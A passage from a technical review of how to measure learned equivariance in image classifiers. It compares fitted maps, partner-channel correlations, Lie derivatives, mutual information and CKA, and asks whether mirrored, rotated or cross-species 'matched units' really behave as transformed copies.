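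Because the definition tolerates approximation, it can accept a map that predicts one transformation fairly well but fails when applied repeatedly. Suppose a map M predicts that, after mirroring, each unit in a matched pair will have 0.9 times its partner's old activation plus 0.1 times its own. Activations of 8 and 2 become 2.6 and 7.4, which is close to a swap. Applying M again gives 6.92 and 3.08, but mirroring a picture twice restores 8 and 2. Although the definition doesn't require it, an analyst can check whether M² is close to the identity for flips, and whether M⁴ is for quarter-turns.

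### Why a map nearly always exists

If φ gives every picture a different list of activations, M exists for any g whatsoever:

M = φ∘g∘φ⁻¹.

This map recovers the picture from the activations, transforms it, and runs the network on the result. It works as well for a rule that replaces every dog with a teapot as it does for mirroring. Lenc and Vedaldi conclude that the structure of M matters as well as its existence.

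Requiring a group doesn't help. If g and h belong to a group, then

M_g M_h = φgφ⁻¹φhφ⁻¹ = φghφ⁻¹ = M_gh,

so the constructed maps compose correctly and form a group action of their own. A layer that distinguishes all photographs therefore satisfies the equation even for an arbitrary list that exchanges people and dogs. The strict view avoids this only because its activation test allows nothing but reordering and positive factors. A supporter of the strict view who relaxed that test would lose most of what the group was supposed to guarantee.

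The construction doesn't apply directly to a matched pair, because the pair has only two activations at each position, which aren't enough to identify a picture. But in a finite sample, a lookup table can replace the construction whenever no two photographs give exactly the same pair of activations.

Lenc and Vedaldi therefore want M to be simple, for example linear, and the same for all images. They prefer simple maps partly because the next step in a network is usually linear. Some kinds of map are more restrictive than others. In a layer with 256 channels, a matrix that mixes channels has 65,536 adjustable numbers, while a permutation only assigns each channel a partner. A permutation that predicts well on new images is therefore much stronger evidence for matched units than a full matrix that does.

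### Fitting maps to a network

Lenc and Vedaldi began with a hand-designed representation, the histogram of oriented gradients. It divides a picture into cells and records the strength of edges in several directions in each cell. Mirroring the picture swaps the cells on the left with those on the right and, within each cell, swaps each edge direction with its mirror image. M is therefore exactly a permutation, as it would be for an ideal feature family.

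They fitted maps for rotations and changes of size on 1,000 photographs and tested them on 1,000 others. Even for a small block of cells, M had about a million coefficients, and ordinary least squares overfitted badly. The best method let each output depend on only five inputs, which left 0.2% of the coefficients nonzero. For a half-turn, where an exact permutation exists, this method recovered it without error, but least squares did not. A flexible fit can therefore miss a real symmetry as well as find a false one.

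They then turned to AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with five convolutional layers. At each of these layers, they fitted a map to compensate for a transformation of the picture by moving the activations to their new positions and then mixing channels within a small neighbourhood. The table shows the share of ImageNet validation pictures that the network misclassified. The share was 43% on unaltered pictures.

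| Where the map was applied | Horizontal flip | Vertical flip | Quarter-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 44% | 75% | 75% |
| Layer 1 | 43% | 43% | 44% |
| Layer 2 | 45% | 46% | 46% |
| Layer 3 | 45% | 46% | 47% |
| Layer 4 | 44% | 48% | 49% |
| Layer 5 | 44% | 51% | 53% |

For vertical flips and quarter-turns, a linear map corrected most of the resulting error at every layer and nearly all of it at the first. The later layers were harder to correct, which Lenc and Vedaldi attribute to their more specialised features. These results are impressive because such transformations were rare in training, but they don't imply matched units. When Lenc and Vedaldi fitted sparse maps for vertical flips, the best setting allowed each output to depend on 25 inputs, whereas five had been enough for the hand-designed features.

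The column for horizontal flips provides the least evidence about matched pairs, although flipping should exchange left- and right-facing heads. Without any map, the network classified mirrored pictures almost as well as ordinary ones, so a map could improve classification very little. Using a criterion based on classification, the team counted 255 of the 256 channels in layer 5 as approximately invariant to horizontal flips. A unit for left-facing heads could meet this criterion without responding to right-facing heads if later layers treat the two directions alike.

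The scoring method also affects which map looks best. From layer 3 onwards, maps fitted to preserve classification led to fewer classification errors, while maps fitted to reproduce the activations matched them much more closely. The activations are the better target for a claim about units.

The team also tested whether the maps carry over to new subjects. They fitted maps for rotation on pictures without cats, then used them to estimate how far cats' heads were tilted. With features from layer 3, the average error was 11.6°, compared with 13.3° when the software recomputed the features for each candidate rotation. With layer 5, the fitted maps did worse, at 13.4° compared with 10.1°. Always guessing the same angle gave an error of 23.8°. Since the maps were fitted without cats, they had evidently captured something about rotation itself.

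### Looking for a partner channel by channel

Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, set out to replace Olah and colleagues' manual inspection with a score based on finding the best partner for each channel. For a quarter-turn, they run the network on the rotated picture and take one channel's grid of activations. They also run it on the original picture and rotate every channel's grid. The channel's score is the highest correlation between its grid and any of the rotated grids, and the layer's score is the average over its channels. To score invariance, they compare the channel's responses to the two pictures directly.

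They use correlation because cosine similarity, the more common choice, depends on the average level of activity. Activations of (10, 11) and (11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.995 but a correlation of −1, because one rises where the other falls. Correlation is also unaffected by a constant factor, so a unit that always responds twice as strongly as its partner still matches it perfectly, as the strict view allows.

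This is the closest of the general measures to the idea of a feature family, but it doesn't establish that the channels form one. Two channels can have the same best partner, in which case no permutation relates them. For a half-turn, the best partner of a channel's partner might also be a third channel instead of the original one. The highest of several hundred correlations will be fairly high even by chance, so the score needs a baseline from channels or pictures that should not match.

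Bruintjes and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits and found much more equivariance than invariance to quarter-turns in the early and middle layers. The network had apparently learned rotated copies of features in separate channels more often than features that look the same after rotation. This happened even when the training digits were upright, and training on rotated digits instead made no visible difference until late in the network.

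### Measures that need the output action in advance

Other measures fix M beforehand and report how far the network departs from it. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) averages the distance between f(gx) and g·f(x) over a set of pictures and a group. Kvinge and colleagues acknowledge that for hidden layers the right action "may not be obvious". For ordinary convolutional networks, their main measure assumes that rotating the picture rotates each channel's grid and leaves the channels in place. A perfect family of curve detectors would score badly, because rotation moves activity between channels. They treat exchanges of channels separately in an appendix. The main measure's assumption limits one of their conclusions, that networks trained on rotated pictures don't tend to become invariant by learning equivariant layers.

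Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, use very small transformations. Write g_t for a rotation by the angle t. The Lie derivative is the limit of

[g_t⁻¹·f(g_t·x) − f(x)] / t

as t shrinks to zero. In words, one rotates the picture slightly, runs the network, rotates the output back, and asks how fast the result moves away from the original output. For an equivariant function it doesn't move at all. The average squared size of this quantity, divided by the number of outputs, is the local equivariance error.

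This measure has the advantage of splitting a network's total error into contributions from its layers. Gruver and colleagues found that much of the error came from steps that lower the grid's resolution and from nonlinear functions such as ReLU. Both can produce detail too fine for the grid, which then appears as a false coarse pattern and moves by the wrong amount when the image moves.

However, the measure only works for continuous transformations. No sequence of small rotations or shifts of a picture adds up to mirroring it, so the measure can't assess left- and right-facing heads. Snout length suits it better, because length can change by arbitrarily small amounts, and such changes stay within the range of lengths unless the snout is already at one end. But someone would first have to specify how activity should move between the units when a snout grows by a millimetre.

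A network that barely responds to its input can also have a low error. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) reports the local equivariance error for networks that process sets of points. A network designed to be exactly equivariant to rotation scored 0.9999, while an untrained one scored 0.2518. The untrained network scored lower because its outputs were nearly constant and rotation hardly changed them, not because it was more equivariant. Kvinge and colleagues also report that networks with random weights can be more invariant than trained ones. Units that barely respond to anything could therefore score well as a feature family.

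### Tests that need no map at all

If a layer is equivariant to a group, its activations before and after a transformation determine each other, because the action on activations has an inverse. Schlesinger and colleagues test this without fitting or assuming a map between the two sets of activations. They use normalised mutual information, 2I / (H₁ + H₂), where I is the information the two sets share and H₁ and H₂ are the information in each. It is 1 if each set determines the other and 0 if they are independent.

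They demonstrated the test with two filters on all 65,536 possible 4×4 pictures of black and white pixels. Sobel-X measures how brightness changes from left to right, and the Laplacian compares each pixel with its surroundings in the same way in all four directions. They reduced each filter's output to two levels and added these up within each quarter of the picture.

| Rotation | Sobel-X | Laplacian |
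|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.1954 | 1 |
| 180° | 1 | 1 |
| 270° | 0.1954 | 1 |

After a quarter-turn, Sobel-X measures the original top-to-bottom change. Its new output shares only 1.27 of 6.49 bits with the old one, which gives a mutual information score of 0.1954. A half-turn reverses left and right, so the output only changes sign. If brightness is 2 on the left and 5 on the right, the difference is 3 before a half-turn and −3 after it. A measure that required the same 3 in the rotated position would report a large error. The mutual information score is still 1, because the sign change loses no information.

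ReLU would change this result. A single Sobel-X unit followed by ReLU has an activation of 3 before the half-turn and 0 afterwards, but it would also have an activation of 0 afterwards if the original were 4. Adding a second unit with the opposite weights creates a matched pair that preserves the original value, since the pair's activations go from (3, 0) to (0, 3).

A score below 1 rules out exact equivariance, but a score of 1 doesn't establish it, because any one-to-one relation gives 1, including the one constructed from φ⁻¹. Schlesinger and colleagues demonstrate the problem by shuffling the pairs, so that each picture's output is compared with that of an unrelated picture. With no filter, a picture and its rotated copy share all 16 bits, but so do the shuffled pairs, because every picture is unique and a lookup table can connect any two lists of unique items. The comparison is informative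 only when many pictures have the same output, as with the coarse outputs of the Laplacian, where the true pairs share 7.32 bits and the shuffled pairs share 0.82.

Real activations vary continuously, so almost every picture produces a unique pattern. For real networks the team therefore uses centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two tables. One records how similar the activations are for each pair of original pictures, and the other does the same for the transformed pictures. CKA is 1 if the tables are proportional after centering. An action that preserves lengths and angles, such as an exchange of units, always gives 1, so a lower value rules out any such action. But if two matched units differ in strength, the action must rescale them as well as exchange them. This changes the similarities, so CKA can drop even though the pair would count as equivariant under the strict view.

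CKA can also err in the opposite direction, staying high when equivariance error rises. In one test, careless thinning of the activation grid raised the directly measured error from 0.134 to 0.217, while CKA stayed above 0.999. Fitted maps have a different limitation, because a poor linear fit doesn't prove that a transformation destroyed information. When Schlesinger and colleagues added squared quantities to the outputs of the Laplacian, the old and new outputs still determined each other, but no linear map related them, and the best fits left residuals of about 0.7. CKA was 0.74, well above the 0.007 for Sobel-X, which isn't equivariant to quarter-turns.

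*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) also avoids specifying a map. It looks for patterns across grid positions that correlate before and after the transformation, and reports separate scores for equivariance and invariance. Schlesinger and colleagues found that the equivariance score detects a rotated grid but indicates lost information when the transformation also mixes channels. The score would therefore miss the exchanges between channels that define feature families.

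### What networks learn

With that caveat, Lin and colleagues found that equivariance to small rotations, shifts and changes of size fell with depth in the network ResNet-18, from about 0.95 in early layers, while invariance rose from 0.11 to 0.34. Adding transformed pictures to the training data raised equivariance in the deeper layers from about 0.45 to 0.62, and invariance in the deepest layer from 0.28 to 0.41. Schlesinger and colleagues likewise found that such training increased equivariance in most tasks, but not in colouring black-and-white pictures, perhaps because colouring depends more on texture than on position.

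Studies disagree on whether convolutional networks learn more equivariance than transformers, which process a picture as a set of patches. Gruver and colleagues measured 410 image classifiers and found no significant difference between networks with similar accuracy. Bruintjes and colleagues found less equivariance in a transformer than in four convolutional networks. The results are compatible because Gruver and colleagues compared the networks' final outputs, while Bruintjes and colleagues found the difference in the intermediate layers. Their transformer had the highest rotation score of all after it pooled its activations over positions. A network's final outputs are therefore a poor guide to whether its hidden layers contain matched features.

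How equivariant a model is also depends on the images used to test it. Gruver and colleagues found more equivariance error on test images than on training images, and still more on medical images unlike anything in the training data. A family of dog detectors could similarly match well on ImageNet photographs and poorly on drawings.

Some symmetries are easier to learn than others. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* trained a small transformer to classify three-dimensional shapes, using a limited number of transformed copies of each shape. The transformer needed few copies to learn invariance to shifts, rotations and changes of size. It needed many more for transformations that distort angles, such as shears, and still performed worse on them. On one dataset of everyday objects, combinations of shifts and rotations were harder to learn than either alone. A model exactly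 equivariant to both would also be equivariant to their combinations, but small errors on each can add up to larger ones when the transformations are combined.

The same experiments included a preliminary test of equivariance, in which the network had to predict directions that rotate with the shape. Its errors were mostly low, even for transformations larger than those in training. The researchers didn't know how the network's hidden activations should rotate, so they checked whether the similarities between them stayed the same, which is close to the idea behind CKA. These tests covered only small networks and geometric transformations, so they provide no ranking for snout length or category swaps.

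### Applying the measures to a category swap

Lenc and Vedaldi's definition is not limited to geometry. *Probing the Equivariance of Image Embeddings* already covers changes such as recolouring and imitating a painting style. It trains small networks, called probes, to predict from a picture's activations which change was applied to it. For a category swap, a successful probe would show only that the activations distinguish people from dogs. The measures above are stricter, and they differ in what they would need to be applied to such a swap.

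| Measure | Usable for a category swap? | Paired images |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted map (Lenc and Vedaldi) | Yes | Many scenes with a person and the same scenes with a dog, some kept back for testing |
| Partner channels (Bruintjes and colleagues) | Yes, leaving positions unchanged | The same, with the dog in the person's place and of similar size, because the score compares positions |
| Average deviation (Kvinge and colleagues) | Yes, after specifying which units exchange | A fixed partner for every picture, so that swapping twice restores it |
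| Lie derivative (Gruver and colleagues) | No, since the swap has no small steps | A gradual series from person to dog, which would test a different transformation |
| Mutual information (Schlesinger and colleagues) | Only for a few units with coarse activation levels | Many pairs for each combination of levels |
| CKA (Schlesinger and colleagues) | Yes, as a way to rule out an exchange | The same pairs as for a fitted map, plus shuffled ones |
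| SEIS (Lin and colleagues) | No, since it misses exchanges between channels | None would help |

The shuffled pairs should still join each person with a dog, as in the proposed test with rendered scenes. If they join people with people as often as with dogs, the true pairs will fit better merely because the units distinguish people from dogs.

Several of the measures would also give a perfect score without any match between units. Consider an example with no dog detector, only the human unit, which has an activation of 6 for every person and 1 for every dog. The swap changes each 6 to a 1 and each 1 to a 6. The linear rule "7 minus the old activation" predicts this exactly, the old and new activations determine each other, and CKA is 1.

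Fixing M in advance as a swap of two units, possibly with one positive factor, prevents this. The lone human detector then fails because there is no second unit to receive its activation of 6.

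## Do the matched units behave as transformed copies?

Nearly every definition of equivariance requires the two units in a matched pair to respond alike under the relevant change. Researchers have tested this thoroughly for rotation, indirectly for mirrored objects, and hardly at all for species.

### What the 2020 evidence consisted of

Besides rotating pictures, the OpenAI team tested the ten curve detectors in other ways. One researcher sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, according to whether they contained a curve in one unit's preferred orientation. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of that unit's average activation. The team also drew curves in different colours and found that colour hardly mattered.

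Even in this family, two curve detectors can have similar bell-shaped responses overall and still respond differently to a particular curve and its rotated copy. This is because barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve could shift a unit's activation by several standard deviations.

Olah and colleagues report no comparable experiment for mirrored pairs, snout length, species or camera perspective. They show feature visualisations, which are synthetic pictures that software adjusts until a unit responds as strongly as possible. For some mirrored pairs, they also show the weights.

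A feature visualisation shows what a unit responds to most strongly, but not how strongly it responds to other pictures. Suppose one unit responds to left-facing dog heads at 8 and left-facing wolf heads at 6, while its supposed partner responds to right-facing dog heads at 8 and right-facing wolf heads at 1. The two visualisations would show mirror-image dog heads, although the units would respond very differently to wolves. Photographs that strongly activate a unit can also be misleading. Many of the photographs that most strongly activated one curve detector showed clocks, and it took further tests to confirm that the unit was responding to curves.

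### Mirrored objects in trained networks

The most detailed evidence on left and right comes from neuroscience. In one face-responsive region of the macaque brain, neurons distinguish a profile from a frontal view but respond almost equally to left and right profiles. In *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024) looked for the same behaviour in image classifiers. They rendered 25 objects in each of nine categories, including faces, animals and cars, from nine directions between left and right profile, producing 2,025 pictures with a plain grey background. For objects with matching left and right sides, the plain background removes most of the difference between turning the object to the opposite view and mirroring the picture.

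For each object and each layer of AlexNet, the team made a table of how much the activations differed between every two views. They correlated this table with a copy that replaced one view in each pair with its mirror view. The correlation is high if the layer distinguishes a profile from a frontal view but not left from right. For faces, animals, chairs, aeroplanes and tools, the correlation stayed below 0.1 in the convolutional layers and rose above 0.6 in the first fully connected layer, where each unit combines activations from the whole picture. Cars and boats, whose front and back halves are also roughly alike, had high correlations from the first layer. The correlation did not jump this way in an untrained AlexNet.

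Replacing the fully connected layer with a plain average over positions gave similar scores, so the jump does not depend on a special arrangement of weights. If mirroring a picture changes a channel's activations from (0, 6, 3) to (3, 6, 0), their average stays 3. The team measured this mirroring directly by correlating each channel's activations for the flipped picture with a flipped copy of its original activations. In the trained network, this score rose through the convolutional layers for both ordinary photographs and rendered objects. It was higher for horizontal flips than for vertical flips or quarter-turns.

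These results are weaker evidence for mirrored pairs than they might seem. Like Kvinge and colleagues' main measure, the flip score compares each channel only with itself, so a perfectly matched pair would score badly. High scores in the later layers therefore suggest units that respond to both directions. The low view correlations in the convolutional layers could come from mirrored pairs, in which each unit responds very differently to left and right, but they could also come from units with no partner.

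The same tables could test this more directly, because exchanging matched units and mirroring their grids preserves the differences between views. The difference between a left profile and a left half-profile should therefore equal the difference between a right profile and a right half-profile. A clear inequality would rule out a layer made up entirely of matched pairs, though equality would not show which units are partners.

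Farzmahdi and colleagues also kept the most important quarter of a picture's pixels, shuffled the remaining patches, and found that the symmetric response to left and right views largely survived. AlexNet therefore seems to rely partly on detecting an object's parts in any arrangement. Olah and colleagues were surprised not to find this crude way of achieving invariance in InceptionV1's dog-head circuit.

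To find out what causes the symmetry, the team trained four networks with the same design on different data.

| Training data | Do mirrored pictures share a label? | Mirror-symmetric response to faces |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | Yes | Considerable |
| Photographs of house numbers | No mirrored digits | Very low |
| House numbers, half of them mirrored | Yes | Considerable |
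| The same pictures, with mirrored digits as ten extra categories | No | Low |

The last two networks learned from identical pictures, so the labels must have made the difference. ImageNet's labels also ignore which way a dog faces, so training favors later layers that respond alike to both directions. But the network may not need to form two matched units first. The network trained to tell mirrored digits apart may even have contained better matched pairs than the others, since the team's correlation would not have detected them.

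### Mirrored photographs as a test

It would be easy to test the head units directly by mirroring thousands of photographs and checking whether the right-facing unit responds to each mirrored photograph, at the mirrored position, as the left-facing unit did to the original. However, mirrored photographs differ slightly from ordinary ones, which complicates the test. In *Visual Chirality*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell whether a photograph had been mirrored, a task on which guessing gives 50% accuracy.

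| Photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People on Instagram, resized | 92% |
| People on Instagram, randomly cropped | 80% |
| The same, without writing | 74% |
| Portraits | 81% |
| General photographs, after training on Instagram | 55–59% |

Besides writing, the networks used cues such as wristwatches, shirt collars and the way people hold their phones. In the portraits, about twice as many people parted their hair in one direction as in the other.

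Some cues came from image processing instead of the scene. Lin and colleagues show that a processing step preserves mirror symmetry if it commutes with mirroring, which is the equivariance equation applied to a camera or to software. For some picture sizes, JPEG compression does not commute with mirroring, so compressing a picture and then mirroring it gives a slightly different result than mirroring it first. Random cropping removes this asymmetry when compression is the only step, but not when the camera has also filled in missing colour values, as most digital cameras do.

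Such differences could affect the two head units during training or during the test. If more training photographs show dogs facing left, the left-facing pathway may end up with stronger or more precise weights, though many training procedures prevent this by mirroring photographs at random. During the test, reversed writing or compression traces could change one unit's response even if the two pathways match perfectly. Computer-rendered dogs would help separate these explanations, because both versions of a rendered picture can be equally free of writing and compression. None of the accuracies above is specific to dogs, and the weak result on general photographs suggests that the effect on dog photographs may be small.

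### Turned objects in the monkey brain

Rotating an object in space is a more demanding change than mirroring its picture. Jagadeesh, Xiao and Livingstone (2024), in *Assessing equivariance in visual neural representations*, tested whether such rotation has a predictable effect in inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the primate visual system important for recognising objects. They recorded 29 neurons in one monkey while it viewed 20 objects, each from 50 camera positions spread evenly over a sphere.

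A rotation matrix relates any two camera positions. The researchers looked for three combinations of the 29 neurons' activity that the same matrices would relate from one view to another. If such combinations exist, the responses to one view predict the responses to all the others. As a control, they repeated the search after randomly reassigning the 50 views.

The three combinations that varied most across the views predicted no better than chance. Combinations that the researchers optimised for the purpose did better than the shuffled control, but no better than a late layer of AlexNet, and worse than AlexNet's early layers and the raw pixels. Neighbouring positions give similar pictures, so a representation can appear somewhat equivariant merely by preserving that similarity, as raw pixels do.

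The team optimised the combinations separately for each object, so even a strong result would not have shown that the same neurons encode "facing left" for different objects. A different analysis of several image classifiers tests this more directly. When the researchers trained a linear readout on some views of every object, it could usually predict the camera position for the remaining views. When they left an object out of the training, the readout did no better than chance on that object, and this was true for every network.

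This is evidence against a code for viewing direction that applies to all objects. It is weaker evidence against left- and right-facing units for dog heads, because a code that worked only for dogs would also fail on an unfamiliar object such as a chair. The cortical result comes from only 29 neurons in one monkey, so it can't rule out equivariance in other neurons.

### From one category to another

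Species pairs raise the question of whether a network handles different categories alike. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) tested this on handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* They altered every training example once, by rotating it, changing the brightness of its background, or thickening or thinning its strokes. They also removed examples until the largest class had 4,828 and the smallest had five. For each type of alteration, they repeated this with 30 orderings of the classes.

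The team then altered new characters in the same way and measured how much the networks' predictions changed. Predictions stayed fairly stable for the large classes but changed much more for the small ones. Showing the small classes more often during training helped but did not remove the difference. The trend persisted when every class had the same number of original characters and the small classes differed only in having fewer altered versions of them. Evidently, the networks had not learned a single way of handling rotation that worked for every character.

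This gives some reason to doubt that human and dog units match closely. InceptionV1 was trained to tell breeds of dog apart but not kinds of people, so the training pressure to handle variation differed between the two species. The human unit might respond less consistently to unusual poses. However, Zhou and colleagues measured final predictions for characters, and hidden units for natural images could behave differently.

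Other results suggest better transfer between categories. Farzmahdi and colleagues found the mirror-symmetric response to faces in a network trained only on digits. Lenc and Vedaldi fitted maps for rotation without cats, and these maps also worked on cats' heads. These findings are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues, who deliberately gave some classes very little variation, whereas every category in the digit experiment included mirrored examples. Transfer also seems easier to find in hidden layers than in final predictions.

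All three experiments apply the same change to different categories, but testing a category swap requires pairs of pictures in which one object replaces another. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) studies such replacements in models that convert a whole scene into a single vector. It uses simple arithmetic on the vector for a two-object scene to replace one object's contribution with another's. In most settings, the edited vector matched the intended new scene well enough to retrieve it and identify its objects. Estimating each object's contribution separately for each position made little difference.

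This gives some support to the idea that exchanging objects can have a regular effect inside a network. But retrieval can succeed even if the activations don't agree, because the right scene only has to match more closely than the alternatives. The edited vectors also describe whole scenes and need not contain any matched units.

In *From Activation to Specificity*, Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026) used edited pictures to test claims about which concepts regions of the human brain respond to. For example, to test whether a region responds to human faces, their software replaces the face in a picture with an animal's face and leaves the rest largely unchanged. A model then predicts how brain activity would differ. The team studied 260 visual concepts. When they chose regions only for responding strongly to a concept, more than 70% were not specific to it. Those regions responded about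 as strongly to edited pictures without the concept or to pictures of related things. Most of these responses were predicted, but the team also used real brain recordings where suitable pictures were available.

The same problem could affect a supposed human unit. Photographs of people often contain clothing and furniture, while photographs of dogs often contain grass, so two units could appear to detect people and dogs while responding partly to the surroundings. Replacing only the person in a photograph would reveal this. For the two units to count as a matched pair, the dog unit's activation must also rise to the level that the human unit's activation predicts.

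### Were the families found or chosen?

A sceptic can object that people found these families by looking for resemblances, so some matches may be coincidences. The OpenAI team described its families in the early layers as "ad-hoc, human defined collections of features". It studied some units for months and others for a few minutes. A layer of 500 units contains 124,750 pairs. If one pair in 10,000 looked alike by coincidence, a search would find about twelve such pairs.

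Olah and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who do such qualitative work may be fooling themselves. As a safeguard, they point to their network with built-in rotations, where similar features formed. Predicting that result was risky, but the prediction concerned only rotated families.

Individual units can also mix unrelated features. If the left-facing head unit also responds to car fronts and the right-facing one to cat legs, the two could match on photographs of dogs and differ on other images. The mismatch would come from treating each unit as a single feature, and the underlying dog features might still match perfectly.

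Gorton used sparse autoencoders to find additional curve features. These fill some of the gaps between the units, which supports this reply. Gorton tested them with the same kind of drawn curves that the OpenAI team had used. One "double curve" unit split mainly into two features for single curves and one for both. When Gorton trained the autoencoder to use fewer features at a time, the feature for both weakened and the single-curve features strengthened, which suggests that the feature for both was an artefact of the method.

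Gorton calls this work a very early report and relies on examples instead of a systematic count. The autoencoder also had eight times as many features as units, which gave it more chances to fill any gap. However, the new features passed a test on drawn curves that was independent of the autoencoder's training.

Gorton's group crosscoder, an autoencoder variant trained on rotated and mirrored pictures, provides a more direct test of the objection that researchers picked the families by eye. To compare two features, Gorton tried all 32 ways of aligning their responses to these pictures and used the best agreement as the measure of similarity. Grouping the features in layer mixed3b by this measure largely reproduced the families that people had already proposed. An ordinary sparse autoencoder separated the families less clearly.

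The method depends on someone choosing the transformations in advance, and Gorton applied it only to rotations and flips in one early layer. It therefore supports equivariance in the curve and line families but provides no evidence about the dog heads, which appear later in the network, or the human and dog units. In principle, pairs of pictures that differ only in species could replace the rotated copies. The method would then look for features that correspond across species without anyone choosing the feature pairs.

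### A test that a human–dog match could fail

To test a proposed match between a human unit and a dog unit, one needs a prediction for each scene. Suppose the human unit has activation H on a scene with a person. When a dog replaces the person, the dog unit should have activation cH, where c is a positive constant that allows for a fixed difference in strength. The reverse replacement should follow the same rule with 1/c. One would estimate c from some scenes and test the prediction on the others.

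The scenes must vary in distance, pose and visibility, because matching averages are weak evidence that the units behave as transformed copies. The activations in the following table are invented for illustration, with c = 1.

| Scene | Human unit, with person | Dog unit, with dog: a match | Dog unit, with dog: no match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the camera | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Further away | 6 | 6 | 4 |
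| Half hidden | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Facing away | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The average is 5 in every column. But in the last column, the dog unit's activation is uncorrelated with the human unit's, so the human unit's response to a scene doesn't help predict the dog unit's.

*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) demonstrates a good way to generate pictures for such a test. It turns a written description of what a monkey neuron responds to into prompts for an image generator, varying the things the neuron should ignore, and checks whether the new pictures change the neuron's predicted response as expected. It also rotates each picture to find the strongest response. A test of matched units that borrowed this step would have to use the same rotation for both units, because choosing the best rotated picture for each unit separately could make two poorly matched units look alike.

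Editing software can leave traces that affect the activations, so the test should start from real photographs of both species and edit each species to look like the other.

| Control | Result that would count against the match |
|---|---|
| Replace the person with a different person | The dog unit's activation rises as much as when a dog appears |
| Replace the person with a chair | The dog unit responds as strongly as it does to the dog |
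| Replace the person with a cat or a horse | The dog unit responds as strongly as it does to the dog, which suggests a general animal detector |
| Try every other unit in the layer as the partner | Many of them fit the prediction as well as the dog unit does |
| Predict the dog unit from the object's size and contrast | The prediction is as good as the one from the human unit |

The last control applies the lesson of the monkey study, where raw pixels did better than the neurons. Most object detectors probably respond more strongly to large, clearly visible objects, so the activations of a human unit and a teapot unit might also be correlated. A specific match has to predict more than this shared response to size and visibility.

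Comparing the score with those of known families would help to interpret it. One could rotate pictures for neighbouring curve detectors, mirror them for the two head units, and score every pair the same way. If the human and dog units scored no better than randomly chosen pairs of object detectors, the claimed match would be wrong. If they scored above the random pairs but well below the curve detectors, that would be evidence of a partial resemblance.

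The units could also fail the test because each mixes several features. One could then repeat the test with directions from a sparse autoencoder, or fit one linear map that applies at every position, as *How Far Does a Shared Linear Map Go?* (2026) does for image edits with no geometric structure. Either way, one must choose the directions or fit the map using different pictures from those in the final test. If the directions passed where the units had failed, the match would hold between features of the network but not between the two units that Olah and colleagues pointed to.

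## Can approximate matches shorten circuit analysis?

A matched pair can save an analyst work whether or not it counts as equivariant. How much it saves depends on how many weights the match ties together, how large the remaining differences are, and how long they take to check.

### Counting the savings

If two feature families in successive layers each have k rotated copies, and every unit in the first connects to every unit in the second, there are k² connections. When the weights are exactly symmetric, each weight depends only on the difference in orientation between the two units it connects, so only k connections are distinct. An analyst then needs to study only ten of the 100 connections between two families of ten curve detectors. Two matched pairs have four connections, of which two are distinct: one between units that face the same way and one between units that face opposite ways.

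The factor is also k when one of the layers has a single unit that responds equally to every orientation, because that unit's k connections to the family all follow one pattern. If both units are unaffected by the transformation, there is only one connection, but its grid of weights is still constrained. A 5×5 grid has 15 distinct weights instead of 25 if it is left-right symmetric, and seven if it looks the same after a quarter-turn.

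The reductions from independent symmetries multiply. Suppose a layer has four dog-head units, one for each combination of left or right and short or long snout, and the next layer has four more, giving 16 connections. Exchanging left and right halves the number of distinct weights to eight, and exchanging short and long snouts halves it again to four. With three independent two-way symmetries, 64 connections reduce to eight distinct weights. The simplified circuit for a person beside an animal has eight weights. Mirroring reduces these to four distinct weights, and swapping the person and animal categories reduces them to two, +1 and −1.

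The real reduction is smaller than these figures, partly because the families in both layers must share the transformations. If one layer has eight evenly spaced orientations and the next has ten, the only rotations that permute both families are the identity and the half-turn, so the 80 connections reduce to 40 rather than to eight or ten. The weights might still vary smoothly with the difference in angle, but an analyst would have to establish that separately.

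The symmetry also has to cover much of the network to shorten the analysis substantially. If 30% of a layer's connections run between families of ten and the rest have no symmetry, the analyst has to study a tenth of the 30% and all of the remaining 70%, or 73% of the original number.

Translation is the only symmetry that covers a whole convolutional layer and needs no checking. Olah and colleagues consider it one of their biggest advantages over neuroscientists, who face tens of thousands of shifted copies of a feature where a convolutional network has one unit. They hope that the right equivariant architecture could simplify the early layers by "another order of magnitude". In networks designed to be symmetric, the copies are exact and nobody has to find them. For families that form during training, ten copies could shorten the analysis by at most a factor of ten.

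### Tied weights without a group

These savings come from knowing that certain weights are equal, which doesn't require a group. Suppose two layers each have a unit for short, medium and long snouts, and the weight between two units depends only on how many steps longer the second snout is. The difference ranges from −2 to 2, so the analyst has five distinct weights to study instead of nine, even though lengthening a snout is not a group action.

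For k lengths there are 2k − 1 distinct weights, compared with only k for k orientations, because rotations wrap around. Among ten orientations, a turn of 324° in one direction is the same as a turn of 36° in the other, but making a length nine steps longer is not the same as making it one step shorter. Ten lengths would have 19 distinct weights among 100 connections, or about a fifth as many weights as connections.

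A missing member only slightly reduces how much matching shortens the analysis. If two families of ten curve detectors each lack one unit, the 81 remaining connections still have ten distinct weights. The analysis is then shortened by a factor of 8.1 instead of 10, even though the families no longer meet the strict definition of equivariance.

Unlike a list of equal weights, a group guarantees that exchanging the inputs exchanges the outputs. The next layer then receives exchanged inputs, so the analyst can follow the symmetry through several layers. When weights are equal only where the units exist, as with snouts, effects at the ends of the range can break the pattern one layer later. If the group acts on images, the analyst can also rotate or mirror any photograph and check whether the expected unit responds.

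### A template and a residual

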